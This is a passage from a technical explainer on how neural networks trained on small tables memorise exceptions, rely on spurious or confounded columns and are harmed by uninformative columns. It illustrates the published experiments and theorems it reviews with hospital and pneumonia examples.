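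Removal tests also give less direct evidence than the image pairs. Deleting an example removes everything the network could learn from it, including patterns it shares with other examples. A random selection contains many easy examples that the network doesn't need.

No published work appears to test the long-tail theory on dense networks trained on tables. Li and colleagues cite confirmation only from images and text. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) studies Adult, a large census table, but with models that generate artificial rows. Memorisation fell by 38% when the 10% of rows that these models memorised most were removed, compared with 16% when rows were removed at random. Memorisation was therefore concentrated in certain rows, but this doesn't show whether memorising those rows would help a model predict.

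Older research on other kinds of model found a similar trade-off. In *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, Weiss and Hirsh studied learned rules that cover only a few training rows. These rules have much higher error rates than others, yet accurate prediction requires them. When Weiss and Hirsh added noise to two real datasets, these rules produced a disproportionate share of the errors. The paper gives an example from a table of votes, where the smallest rules together covered 20% of the correctly classified test rows but more than 90% of the errors. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel tested models that store their training examples. Deleting exceptional examples tended to reduce accuracy on four language tasks.

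A direct test on tables would take little computing power. An experimenter could train 2,000 small networks on 600 rows, then compare accuracy after removing the most memorised rows with accuracy after removing random ones. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the differences in the image and text experiments were only about one percentage point, while accuracy measured on 120 held-out rows has a standard error of nearly four points. A convincing test would therefore need many tables or many repeated splits.

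## A misleading column combined with memorised exceptions

Memorising a rare but correct row can help a network when the rest of what it has learned is sound. But if the network relies on a spurious column, memorising hides the mistake, because the memorised rows are the ones where relying on that column would have produced wrong predictions.

Suppose a network is trained to predict a disease from a table of 1,000 patients, 500 from each of two hospitals. Hospital A specialises in the disease, so 450 of its patients have it, compared with 50 at hospital B. The hospital column agrees with the label in 900 rows. The network can reach 100% training accuracy by predicting disease for patients at A and no disease for patients at B, and memorising the 100 exceptions. In a later year when half of each hospital's patients have the disease, its accuracy on new patients drops to 50%.

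The table also contains a blood test that gives the right answer for 80% of patients at either hospital. Another network could rely on the test and memorise the 200 patients for whom it is wrong. If memorised rows don't affect predictions for new patients, the networks compare as follows:

| | Relies on the hospital | Relies on the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows memorised | 100 | 200 |
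| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new patients from the same source | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy where hospital and disease are unrelated | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on new patients who contradict the hospital pattern | 0% | 80% |

As with the bank's branch column, validation rows from the same source would favour the network that relies on the hospital. That network also memorises less, with an average memorisation score of 0.10 instead of 0.20, so a low score doesn't show that a network has learned the right pattern. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that over-parameterised models tend towards solutions that require memorising few rows, which in this table means relying on the hospital.

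### A simulated table with 3,000 rows

Sagawa and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated table with 3,000 rows and 200 columns. The 100 core columns each contain the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The 100 spurious columns each contain another attribute, also +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of rows, and the other 300 are the minority rows.

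A single core column is a weak predictor of the label, but averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 10/√100 = 1. This average still gives the wrong label in about 16% of rows. The average of the spurious columns identifies the attribute almost perfectly. A model would therefore have to memorise about 480 rows if it relied on the core columns, but only 300 if it relied on the spurious ones.

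The model was a simplified network whose hidden layer had fixed random weights, so training adjusted only the output weights. Sagawa and colleagues varied the number of hidden units and reweighted the loss so that all four combinations of label and attribute counted equally. Each minority row therefore counted nine times as much as a majority row.

The best small model misclassified 28.5% of its worst group, while the worst-group error of large models levelled off at about 55%, slightly worse than guessing, although their average error was lower. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the attribute from the spurious columns and left only noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so size did harm only when the spurious columns contained the attribute.

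The small model's advantage also depended on reweighting. With an ordinary loss, models of every size got more than 48% of their worst group wrong. A small model can rely on a spurious column and get the minority rows wrong in training, so this kind of failure doesn't require memorisation.

When the attribute matched the label in only half of the rows, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one. Raising that share increased the worst-group error for models of all sizes and put large models at a greater disadvantage. Reducing the noise in the spurious columns hardly affected small models but made large ones worse.

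The number of memorised rows explains most of this pattern. Small models began to outperform large ones when the spurious columns were about as noisy as the core columns. At that point, a model that relied only on the spurious columns would have to memorise about 680 rows, compared with 480 for one that relied only on the core columns. These counts are for models that use only one set of columns, but a real model can use both.

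Sagawa and colleagues also proved a theorem for a linear model with one core column, one spurious column and a very large number of noise columns. The noise columns let the model fit each row separately. Training favours the smallest weights that fit every row, and the squared size of these weights depends on how many rows the model has to memorise:

using the spurious column: at most c₁ + c₂ × (minority rows)/σ²

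using the core column: at least c₃ × (all rows)/σ²

Here σ² is the total variance of the noise columns, and the other symbols are constants. Relying on the spurious column requires a smaller weight norm when minority rows are a small enough share of the table. Under the theorem's conditions, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, whereas a reweighted model without noise columns can get below one quarter.

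No small table meets those conditions. They require at least 100 minority rows that make up at most one row in 2,001, so the table needs more than 200,000 rows. For smaller tables, the simulation is better evidence than the theorem.

### Dropping majority rows works better than reweighting

Reweighting fails in large models because training still ends near the smallest weights that fit every label with a margin, and counting a row nine times instead of once does not change those weights.

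Dropping majority rows can change which column those weights favour. In the hospital table, we could keep all 100 minority rows and a random 100 majority rows, with 50 patients for each combination of hospital and disease. A network that relied on the hospital would now have to memorise 100 of the 200 rows, while one that relied on the blood test would memorise only 40.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on their simulated table and on two image datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which few of the men have. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, most of which match the type of bird. After they cut majority rows, larger models had a lower worst-group error than smaller ones on all three datasets.

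On CelebA, the smallest reweighted network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and large reweighted networks exceeded 60%. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, but its average error was 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for a large network trained normally on all the images. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often minority cases will occur where the model is used.

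The Waterbirds experiment is closer to a tabular one because a pretrained image network first turned each of the 4,795 training photographs into a row of numbers. The model with a random hidden layer then classified these rows. With reweighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted every row.

On a small table, dropping rows can leave very little data. The simulated table shrinks to 600 rows, or 20% of the original. Sagawa and colleagues give 10%, but that doesn't match their group sizes. The method also requires someone to know which column is spurious.

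Strong weight decay can be used without dropping any rows. Combined with reweighting, it lowered the worst-group error of large models once it was strong enough to stop them fitting every row, but it raised their average error. It did not help without reweighting, probably because a regularised model can still rely on the spurious column and ignore the exceptions.

### When a network has no need for the better column

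*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) argues that a spurious column does lasting harm only when the network can also memorise the exceptions. Each row in the paper's simulated data has a core column, a spurious column and d columns of noise specific to that row. The spurious column agrees with the label in 90% of training rows but only half of test rows. Multiplying it by γ = 5 makes it easier to learn, because a small weight on large values has a large effect.

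Without the noise columns, the model first learned to use the spurious column, which fitted the majority rows. The remaining errors on the minority rows then caused it to shift to the core column, after which it predicted both groups well. With the noise columns, the model used them to fit the minority rows instead. The training loss fell to zero, so no errors remained to shift the model to the core column.

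Bayat and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for a linear model trained with a vanishing amount of weight decay, λ, on a growing number of rows, n. If the row-specific noise vanishes, the model's predictions on new rows follow the core column. If the noise persists, they follow the spurious column on every new row, provided that

d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ√(d/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the number of majority rows and ≫ means "much larger than".

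The proof assumes that the core column matches the label perfectly, so a model without noise columns can fit every row by switching to the core column. It can't do this if the core column is a blood test that is right 80% of the time. Even a model that can't memorise anything will then rely heavily on the hospital, like the small models that Sagawa and colleagues trained without reweighting. The claim that harm requires both a spurious column and memorisation therefore holds under the proof's assumption but not in general.

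The condition on d also looks too weak. For 1,000 rows, log n is about 7, so a few dozen noise columns might satisfy it, but a linear model with a few dozen weights can't correct 100 exceptions one at a time. The proof bounds the interference between rows by a multiple of λ√(log n/d), whereas its earlier bound on the weights gives √(log n/d)/λ. With this correction, d has to be much larger than (log n)/λ², which is about 690 for 1,000 rows and λ = 0.1.

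### How a table with few columns can identify every row

Preparing a 15-column table for a network can create hundreds of noise columns. A network needs numbers, so analysts commonly replace a category such as postcode with one yes-or-no column for each value, which turns 700 postcodes into 700 columns. When only one patient in the table lives in a postcode, the network can memorise that patient through a single weight without changing its predictions for anyone else in the table. Treating the patient number as a category would let the network memorise every row this way.

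Ordinary measurements can identify rows too. Hardly any two patients share the same age, weight and blood pressure, and a wide hidden layer can turn these differences into signals specific to a few rows. Zhang and colleagues construct a network that can fit every label using one column made by combining the others. With few columns, however, memorising one patient also changes predictions for similar patients. Bayat and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the noise in different rows is almost perpendicular.

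The condition on γ is easier to meet than it looks. Analysts usually rescale columns to the same standard deviation, which would make γ about 1, but several columns may reveal the hospital, such as the ward, the doctor and the scanner model. With weight decay, 25 copies of a column have the same effect as one column multiplied by 5, because the network can use 25 small weights in place of one large one.

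Removing identifiers and merging rare categories would make it harder to memorise exceptions, but this can worsen predictions if the target is noisy. Bayat and colleagues show this in a regression example with one informative column. With a little row-specific noise in the inputs, the model learned the true curve and fitted the target's noise with narrow spikes. With ten times as much input noise, it learned the curve only partly. With no input noise, it could fit the target's noise only by bending the curve through every noisy point, which gave the worst predictions.

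Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, suggest a way to check whether a model uses irrelevant inputs to recall labels. They keep the irrelevant part of a training example, replace the informative part, and see whether the output still follows the original label. For two kinds of very wide network trained to fit every label, they show that approximately

covariance of output and label ≤ A × √(test error) × (standard deviation of the label)

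where the test error is the mean squared error on new rows. A measures how similar the altered example looks to the original in the network's internal representation. The bound falls as the model predicts better, so good prediction leaves less room for this kind of memorisation.

### Shifting the outputs by held-out predictions

Bayat and colleagues propose a remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), that uses a network's predictions on rows it has never seen and so can't have memorised. They train two networks on random halves of the data, and each predicts the labels in the other's half. Training deliberately encourages both networks to rely on spurious patterns, so every row gets a held-out prediction that largely reflects those patterns.

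MAT converts these predictions into calibrated probabilities. In the hospital table, the held-out networks would predict disease for every patient at hospital A. Since 90% of these patients have the disease, MAT assigns them a probability of 0.9. While training the final network, it adds the logarithm of each class's probability to the network's output for that class. If f(x) lists these outputs for row x and p(x) the calibrated probabilities, the loss compares the recorded label with

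softmax(f(x) + log p(x))

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The shift helps because it balances the two groups of rows at the start of training. Each row pushes on the network's outputs with a strength of 1 minus the probability assigned to its recorded label. In ordinary training, an untrained network assigns a probability of about 0.5 to every label, so the 900 majority rows push towards using the hospital column with a combined strength of 450, and the 100 minority rows push against it with a strength of 50. With the shift, the recorded label starts at 0.9 for majority rows and 0.1 for minority rows. Both groups then push with a strength of 90, so their effects on the use of the hospital column initially cancel. The blood test helps predict the label in both groups, so the network still learns to use it.

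Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on two image and two text datasets. These are the results when they knew the groups in the validation data but not in the training data:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, MAT | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA (images) | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
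| MultiNLI (text) | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments (text) | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

When the validation groups were also unknown, MAT still raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 36 points on the first three datasets, but by only 0.9 points on CivilComments. Two earlier methods did better than MAT on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy of about 90.5%. MAT also lowered estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds, and the large difference between majority and minority images mostly disappeared.

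Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting outputs is more robust than reweighting because it changes the solution that training eventually reaches. Their demonstration uses a shift that grows with the network's weights, but the shift in MAT is fixed. A fixed shift matters less as the weights grow, so a network trained for long enough could still memorise the exceptions. In the experiments, early stopping based on worst-group accuracy guarded against this.

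None of these tests used tables, and all the networks had been pretrained on other images or text. On the hospital table, each of the two auxiliary networks would have only 500 rows to learn from, about 50 of them minority rows. A mislabelled row also contradicts its held-out prediction, so MAT would push the final network harder to fit it. The method could therefore harm prediction on a table where most surprising rows are mislabelled.

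### Memorised exceptions as a clue

Deleting the rows with high memorisation scores would make the hospital column even more misleading. If memorisation scores are highest for minority rows, this would remove the 100 memorised patients and leave 900 rows in which the hospital predicts the disease perfectly.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show how badly this can go on images. They selected 10% of the Waterbirds training images in various ways and trained an ordinary network on each selection:

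| Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 96.7% |
| 10% with the lowest difficulty scores | 39.9% | 93.9% |
| 10% with the highest difficulty scores | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 10% chosen by a two-part score | 91.9% | 92.8% |

The difficulty score in the middle rows measures how far a network's predictions are from the labels early in training. It is a rough stand-in for memorisation here because the network learns the background first, so the mismatched images get high difficulty scores. Keeping only the easy images removed most of the exceptions.

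Keeping the hardest images worked well on Waterbirds but not on UrbanCars-B, another image dataset, where it gave a worst-group accuracy of 28.5%, even lower than the 35.6% from keeping the easiest. An image can be hard because its background is misleading or because its subject is difficult to recognise, and a single difficulty score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Fazla and Hashemi therefore compute two scores for each example. They first train a network that gives more weight to examples it already fits well, which makes it rely on the spurious pattern. They then train a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its outputs, much as in MAT, so that it has to learn the core pattern. An example's score under each network is its average loss during training, which approximates Feldman's memorisation score and takes little compute. They first select examples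 with a high loss under the first network, then fill the remaining places with majority examples of varying difficulty for the second. On UrbanCars-B, training on the selected examples instead of the full dataset raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 84.3%.

The method needs no group labels, so it would be useful for tables where nobody knows which column is spurious. But 10% of a 1,000-row table is only 100 rows, and those with the highest loss could include many recording errors. It would be sensible to start by inspecting the high-scoring rows rather than deleting any. If most of them are patients from hospital A without the disease, there is reason to suspect that the hospital column is misleading.

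In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised exceptions inside an image network trained on Waterbirds. They switched off up to three of its channels, the image-network equivalent of units, choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points in a minority group, but by no more than about 2 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels helped the network memorise minority images.

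However, the network had not memorised most of these images. Its accuracy on landbirds over water was 48% in training and 36% in testing, and its accuracy on waterbirds over land was 70% in training and 57% in testing. Memorisation accounts for these gaps of 12 to 13 points, but much of the error was already present in training. The groups are also small. Waterbirds has only 184 training images of landbirds over water, so 12 points is about 22 images.

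You et al. then trained the network to produce similar internal outputs with and without the selected channels. This raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA. The method compares differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same image, which have no obvious equivalent for a row in a table.

### Misleading patterns learned from a few rows

The spurious column has so far applied to most of the table, but a handful of memorised rows can also create a misleading pattern. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to a few training images from one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and measured how often the probability the network assigned to that class rose noticeably.

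With the strongest random pattern, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough for a clear effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered images. In an experiment with natural backgrounds, such as autumn scenes, ten training images had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

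A table can contain the same kind of pattern. Suppose only three of the 1,000 patients have a particular diagnosis code, and all three have the disease. A network may put a large weight on the code, because it distinguishes these patients and the weight doesn't affect predictions for the other 997. This is the useful memorisation of rare cases that Feldman describes if the code is a sign of the disease. But if it is an administrative code that a hospital later assigns to everybody, the large weight could spoil every prediction.

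Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a linear model. Its reliance on the pattern jumped as soon as the share of altered rows rose above zero, if the pattern's column varied little in the other rows. They therefore tried adding random noise to the inputs, which hides such a column's signal, and weight decay, which makes the network less likely to use columns that matter for only a few rows. Both reduced the effect in image networks with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither removed it. Limiting the size of the gradient at each training step did not help unless it also lowered accuracy, and two methods of removing the altered images' influence from a trained network were ineffective.

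Larger networks did not always learn these rare patterns more easily. This differs from what Sagawa and colleagues found for common spurious patterns, so shrinking a network is not a reliable defence against both.

### Subgroup errors on real tables

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) provides the best direct evidence on real tables. Gardner and colleagues compared 17 kinds of model on eight tables, using more than 340,000 combinations of models and settings. Three of the tables are small: German Credit (1,000 rows), Communities and Crime (1,994) and COMPAS, which concerns reoffending (7,215). They divided each table into four groups by two attributes, such as race and sex, and measured each model's accuracy in the group where it was least accurate.

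The comparison included robust networks, which are dense networks with loss functions that emphasise the groups or rows with the highest loss. At the settings with the best overall accuracy, boosted trees and random forests matched or beat every other kind of model in the worst group on all eight tables, even though the trees minimised only average error. On three of the four largest tables, XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, was significantly better than the robust networks, both overall and in the worst group.

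Differences on the small tables are harder to establish. If German Credit had 200 test rows divided evenly among four groups, an accuracy of 80% in one group would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Other models beat the trees' best worst-group accuracy only on the Adult census table and on Communities and Crime, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Overall and worst-group accuracy usually rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87 across tables and methods. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, larger models raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by whether a spurious attribute agrees with the label, so a model that uses the attribute must fail in some of them. Gardner and colleagues use demographic groups, and a column such as sex may have little connection with the label. Their results therefore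 don't show that trees would avoid relying on the hospital column. A decision tree splits on the column that best separates the labels, and in that table it would probably split on the hospital first.

The choice of validation measure mattered more for robust networks than for trees, where it made little difference. Some robust methods minimise the average loss over the worst-predicted share of rows. Networks chosen by this measure could have much lower worst-group accuracy than those chosen by overall accuracy. Trees also took far less computation to tune. On the largest table, 12,000 XGBoost settings took one day on an ordinary processor, whereas 3,250 runs of one robust network took 58 days of GPU time.

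Gardner and colleagues did not measure memorisation or establish why the trees did well. They suggest that averaging many trees may help, or that trees may be better suited to differences between groups in tables. The trees' results may also just reflect better predictions overall. For a small table, boosted trees are a strong baseline for any network trained for robustness, but checking accuracy by group is still necessary.

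### When asthma seemed to protect patients

A misleading column can be dangerous even when a model memorises nothing. The best-known example in tabular data comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and uses records of about 14,000 patients.

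In these records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. Doctors considered patients with asthma high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their death rate. The table included asthma and the outcome, but the models could not separate the risk of the disease from the effect of the extra care. A program that learned simple rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. A hospital that followed this rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

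The neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use it on patients. They could see and correct the asthma rule in the rule-based model, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

This is confounding, where an unrecorded cause (here, intensive care) distorts the relationship between a column and the label. The low death rate was a real pattern in the data, so a small, heavily regularised model would learn it too. The pattern would also appear in held-out patients, because they had received the same care. Balancing the table wouldn't solve the problem. If we dropped rows until equal shares of patients with and without asthma had died, asthma would look harmless, even though the doctors had good reason to think it dangerous.

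Caruana and colleagues instead used a model that adds up a separate curve for each column, plus some terms for pairs of columns. The asthma term visibly lowered the predicted risk, so a doctor who knew about the intensive care could remove or change it before anyone used the model.

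## Uninformative columns and the chance patterns they create

The link between asthma and survival would have appeared in any sample of those pneumonia patients, however large. Small tables also contain patterns that exist only because there are so few rows. A column unrelated to the label, such as the last digit of a patient's phone number, almost always has some correlation with it by chance.

With n rows, the correlation between a column of random numbers and the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.071 for 200 rows. The correlation of a single column exceeds 0.19 in either direction about 0.7% of the time. With 100 columns, the chance that none of them exceeds 0.19 is about 0.993¹⁰⁰, or roughly one half. The strongest correlation is therefore typically about 0.19, and it passes 0.2 in about 36% of tables. Quadrupling the number of rows halves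 it:

| Random columns | Typical strongest correlation, 200 rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Chance correlations in uninformative columns can be stronger than real ones. Suppose a blood test has a true correlation of 0.2 with a disease. In a table of 200 patients that also has 100 random columns, the blood test has only about an even chance of showing the strongest correlation with the disease. With 1,000 patients, it nearly always does.

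Useless columns do more damage in combination. A linear regression on 100 random columns explains, on average, about half (100/199) of the variation in 200 random labels. On new rows, its squared error is about twice that of predicting the mean. With 1,000 rows, it explains 10% of the variation in the training labels, and its squared error on new rows is about 11% higher than that of predicting the mean. A dense network could fit the random labels exactly in either case.

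### Adding, removing and mixing columns

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, tested how much useless columns matter on real tables. They compared tree models with networks on 45 tables, trying about 400 settings of each model on each table. The trees predicted better at every tuning budget. To find out why, they altered the tables and checked whether the gap in performance grew or shrank.

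These experiments used classification tables with numerical columns, two equally common classes and at most 10,000 training rows. Grinsztajn and colleagues list 15 such tables, with a median of 16 columns. The smallest has 3,434 rows, the next smallest has 7,608 and the rest have more than 10,000, so none is close in size to the bank's table. The results are curves of rescaled accuracy, which show the direction of each effect better than its size in percentage points.

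Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked the columns of each table with a random forest and removed the least important ones. Boosted trees lost little accuracy even without half of the columns. Trees trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative and not just duplicates of better ones. The tests compared the boosted trees with a ResNet, a dense network with dropout, normalisation and shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. The ResNet's disadvantage against the trees shrank as more columns were removed.

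On its own this is weak evidence, because any two models will perform more alike as they run out of information to use. The reverse test avoids this problem. When Grinsztajn and colleagues added columns of random numbers, up to as many as the table already had, the ResNet fell further behind both the trees and the FT-Transformer, a network that converts each column into its own list of numbers before combining the lists.

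The effect appeared even though chance correlations are tiny in tables of this size. With 16 random columns and 10,000 rows, the strongest correlation is typically about 0.02, compared with 0.14 with 200 rows. The loss is probably larger on smaller tables, but Grinsztajn and colleagues left those to future work.

They also rotated the tables, replacing the columns with mixtures such as 0.8 × income + 0.6 × debt and 0.8 × debt − 0.6 × income. This loses no information, since the opposite rotation recovers the original columns. Yet every model except the ResNet lost accuracy, and the order reversed, with both kinds of network beating the trees and the ResNet beating the FT-Transformer. Rotation did less harm when they first removed the less important half of the columns. This makes sense if trees benefit from ignoring whole columns, which they can't do once a rotation has mixed the uninformative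 columns with the rest.

In a final test, Grinsztajn and colleagues replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, which removes sharp local patterns. Slight smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks. The researchers conclude that the networks had not been learning these patterns, because networks favour functions that are too smooth. However, averaging also removes label noise. This could help a network that would otherwise memorise the noise, and the gain might hide some of the accuracy it lost from smoothing.

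### Why a dense network needs more rows to ignore a column

A decision tree examines one column at a time and splits on whichever best separates the labels. A useless column affects the tree only if its chance pattern separates them better than any informative column does. This rarely happens at the first split of a large table, but it is common further down, where few rows remain. With 100 random columns and 20 rows, the strongest chance correlation with the labels is typically about 0.58. Averaging many trees removes much of the resulting error.

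In a dense network, every first-layer unit starts with a random weight on every column. The ten-layer network of Olson and colleagues could ignore a useless column only if training shrank that column's 100 weights to zero or made their effects cancel out. Training instead tends to adjust these weights to fit chance patterns in the column.

Training also gives the original columns no special status. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if

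prediction for x after training on S = prediction for Mx after training on MS

where S is the training table, x is a new row and M is any rotation. If the learner starts from random weights, the two predictions only need to have the same distribution.

Dense networks have this property because their first layer uses the columns only through weighted sums, which don't change when the weights are rotated along with the rows. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives two conditions: the first layer must be fully connected, and its starting weights must be zero or come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, as independent normal weights do. Ordinary weight decay preserves the symmetry because rotating the weights doesn't change the sum of their squares. Common optimisers such as Adam partly break it by scaling the step for each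 weight separately, but rotation still made no real difference to the ResNet.

Ng's theorem concerns a table that should be easy to learn, where the label is 1 if one particular column is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. For any rotationally invariant learner, there is a table of this kind for which an error of at most ε, with a probability above 99%, requires

number of rows ≥ c × d/ε

where d is the number of columns, c is a constant and ε is below 1/8.

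The proof starts from a classical result about linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the columns with a threshold. For any learner, there is some linear rule and some distribution of rows for which the learner needs at least c × d/ε training rows. We can rotate the table so that the weighted sum becomes the first column, and the rule then depends only on that column. But a rotationally invariant learner makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so it still needs at least as many rows.

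With c = 1 and ε = 10%, 15 columns would require 150 rows. Adding 100 useless columns would raise this to 1,150, almost twice as many rows as the bank's table has. A good method for selecting columns needs a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of d, which rises here from 2.7 to 4.7. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and an ordinary table may need far fewer rows.

Ng proves a guarantee for logistic regression with an L1 penalty: the number of training rows it needs grows at most logarithmically with the number of uninformative columns. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which favours models that use few columns. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have the same sum of squares, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.4. In simulations with 100 training rows and 1,000 columns, only one of them useful, the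 error was still low with an L1 penalty but approached 50% with a penalty on squared weights.

The labels in Ng's theorem contain no noise. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear task where the labels are noisy and only one column matters. It proves that rotationally invariant learners still do worse than simple alternatives when the table has at least as many rows as columns, as most tables do. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar limit for classification with the commonly used logistic loss.

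More rows should make the useful columns easier to find, and the benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues provides some evidence of this. On the few tables large enough to test it, increasing the training rows from 10,000 to 50,000 narrowed the performance gap between the networks and the trees in some cases.

### A separate penalty for every weight

Shavitt and Segal (2018), in *Regularization Learning Networks*, make a dense network more selective by giving each weight its own penalty. Their training loss is

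prediction error + sum over all weights of exp(λᵢ) × |wᵢ|

where λᵢ controls the penalty on weight wᵢ. A network can have millions of these penalties, far too many to tune on validation rows. Minimising the training loss would not work either, because it would push every penalty towards zero. Shavitt and Segal instead update the weights on one batch of rows, then check how each penalty affected the error on the next batch. This leads to the rule

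new λᵢ = λᵢ + ν × η × gᵢ × rᵢ

where rᵢ is the slope of the penalty with respect to the weight in the last step, gᵢ is the slope of the error on the next batch, and η and ν are the step sizes for the weights and penalties. If shrinking a weight would also lower the next batch's error, gᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign and the penalty rises. If shrinking it would raise the error, the penalty falls. After each update, all the λᵢ are shifted equally to keep their average fixed, so stronger penalties on some weights allow weaker ones on others.

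This suppresses weights that fit a pattern present in one batch but missing from the next. It is less clear that it can suppress a chance correlation that runs through the whole table, because such a correlation appears, on average, in every batch, just as a real pattern of the same strength would.

Shavitt and Segal tested the method on 2,574 people, predicting nine traits such as cholesterol and blood sugar from gut bacteria, age, sex and body mass index. The ordinary networks had regularisation too, but without a separate penalty for each weight. Both kinds of network explained less variance than boosted trees:

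| Network | Average shortfall in R², single models | Average shortfall in R², ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 points | 9 points |
| Separate penalties | 2 points | 1.4 points |

Here a point is 0.01 of R². The gain over an ordinary network is large, since the boosted trees explained only about 23% of the variance on average. Shavitt and Segal report an improvement for single networks of a factor of 2.57 in their results and 2.75 in their conclusion. Combining the new networks with boosted trees gave the best or joint-best score on eight of the nine traits. The average gain over an ensemble of boosted trees alone was about 0.6 points.

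The new networks were much more selective. In one trained to predict long-term blood sugar, 82% of the columns had no effect because all their weights were zero. The ordinary network used every column, even though its penalty was stronger than the average penalty in the new network. Selectivity mattered most when a few columns predicted the traits far better than the rest, as age, sex and body mass index did compared with most of the bacteria. After Shavitt and Segal removed those three columns, the new networks' advantage over ordinary networks fell from 9 points to 2. These results all come from one group of people, and Shavitt and Segal did not test the method by adding columns known to be useless.

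### Selecting columns before training

It is simpler to remove useless columns before training the network. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) compared ways of doing this on 12 mostly large tables, some with hundreds of thousands of rows. They added columns of random numbers, noisy copies of existing columns, or products of two existing columns, until the added columns made up half or three quarters of the total. They ranked all the columns with each selection method, then trained a new network on the top-ranked ones, keeping as many as the table originally had.

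Their own method, Deep Lasso, first trains a network to minimise

α × loss + (1 − α) × Σⱼ ‖∂loss/∂xⱼ‖

where xⱼ is the list of values in column j and α sets the balance between the two parts. The second part penalises the network for depending on a column, as measured by how much the loss changes when that column's values change slightly. The same measure then ranks the columns. Averaging the published scores over the eight classification tables gives:

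| Added columns | Share of all columns | Dense network, all columns | Dense network after Deep Lasso | XGBoost, all columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Random | 75% | 66.8% | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrupted copies | 50% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Corrupted copies | 75% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.4% |
| Products | 50% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Products | 75% | 73.2% | 73.8% | 74.7% |

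Selecting columns raised the dense network's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when three quarters of the columns were random, but by about half a point when the extra columns were products, which can carry useful information. The networks trained on all columns already used early stopping, with dropout and weight decay tuned for each table, so these common remedies did not solve the problem.

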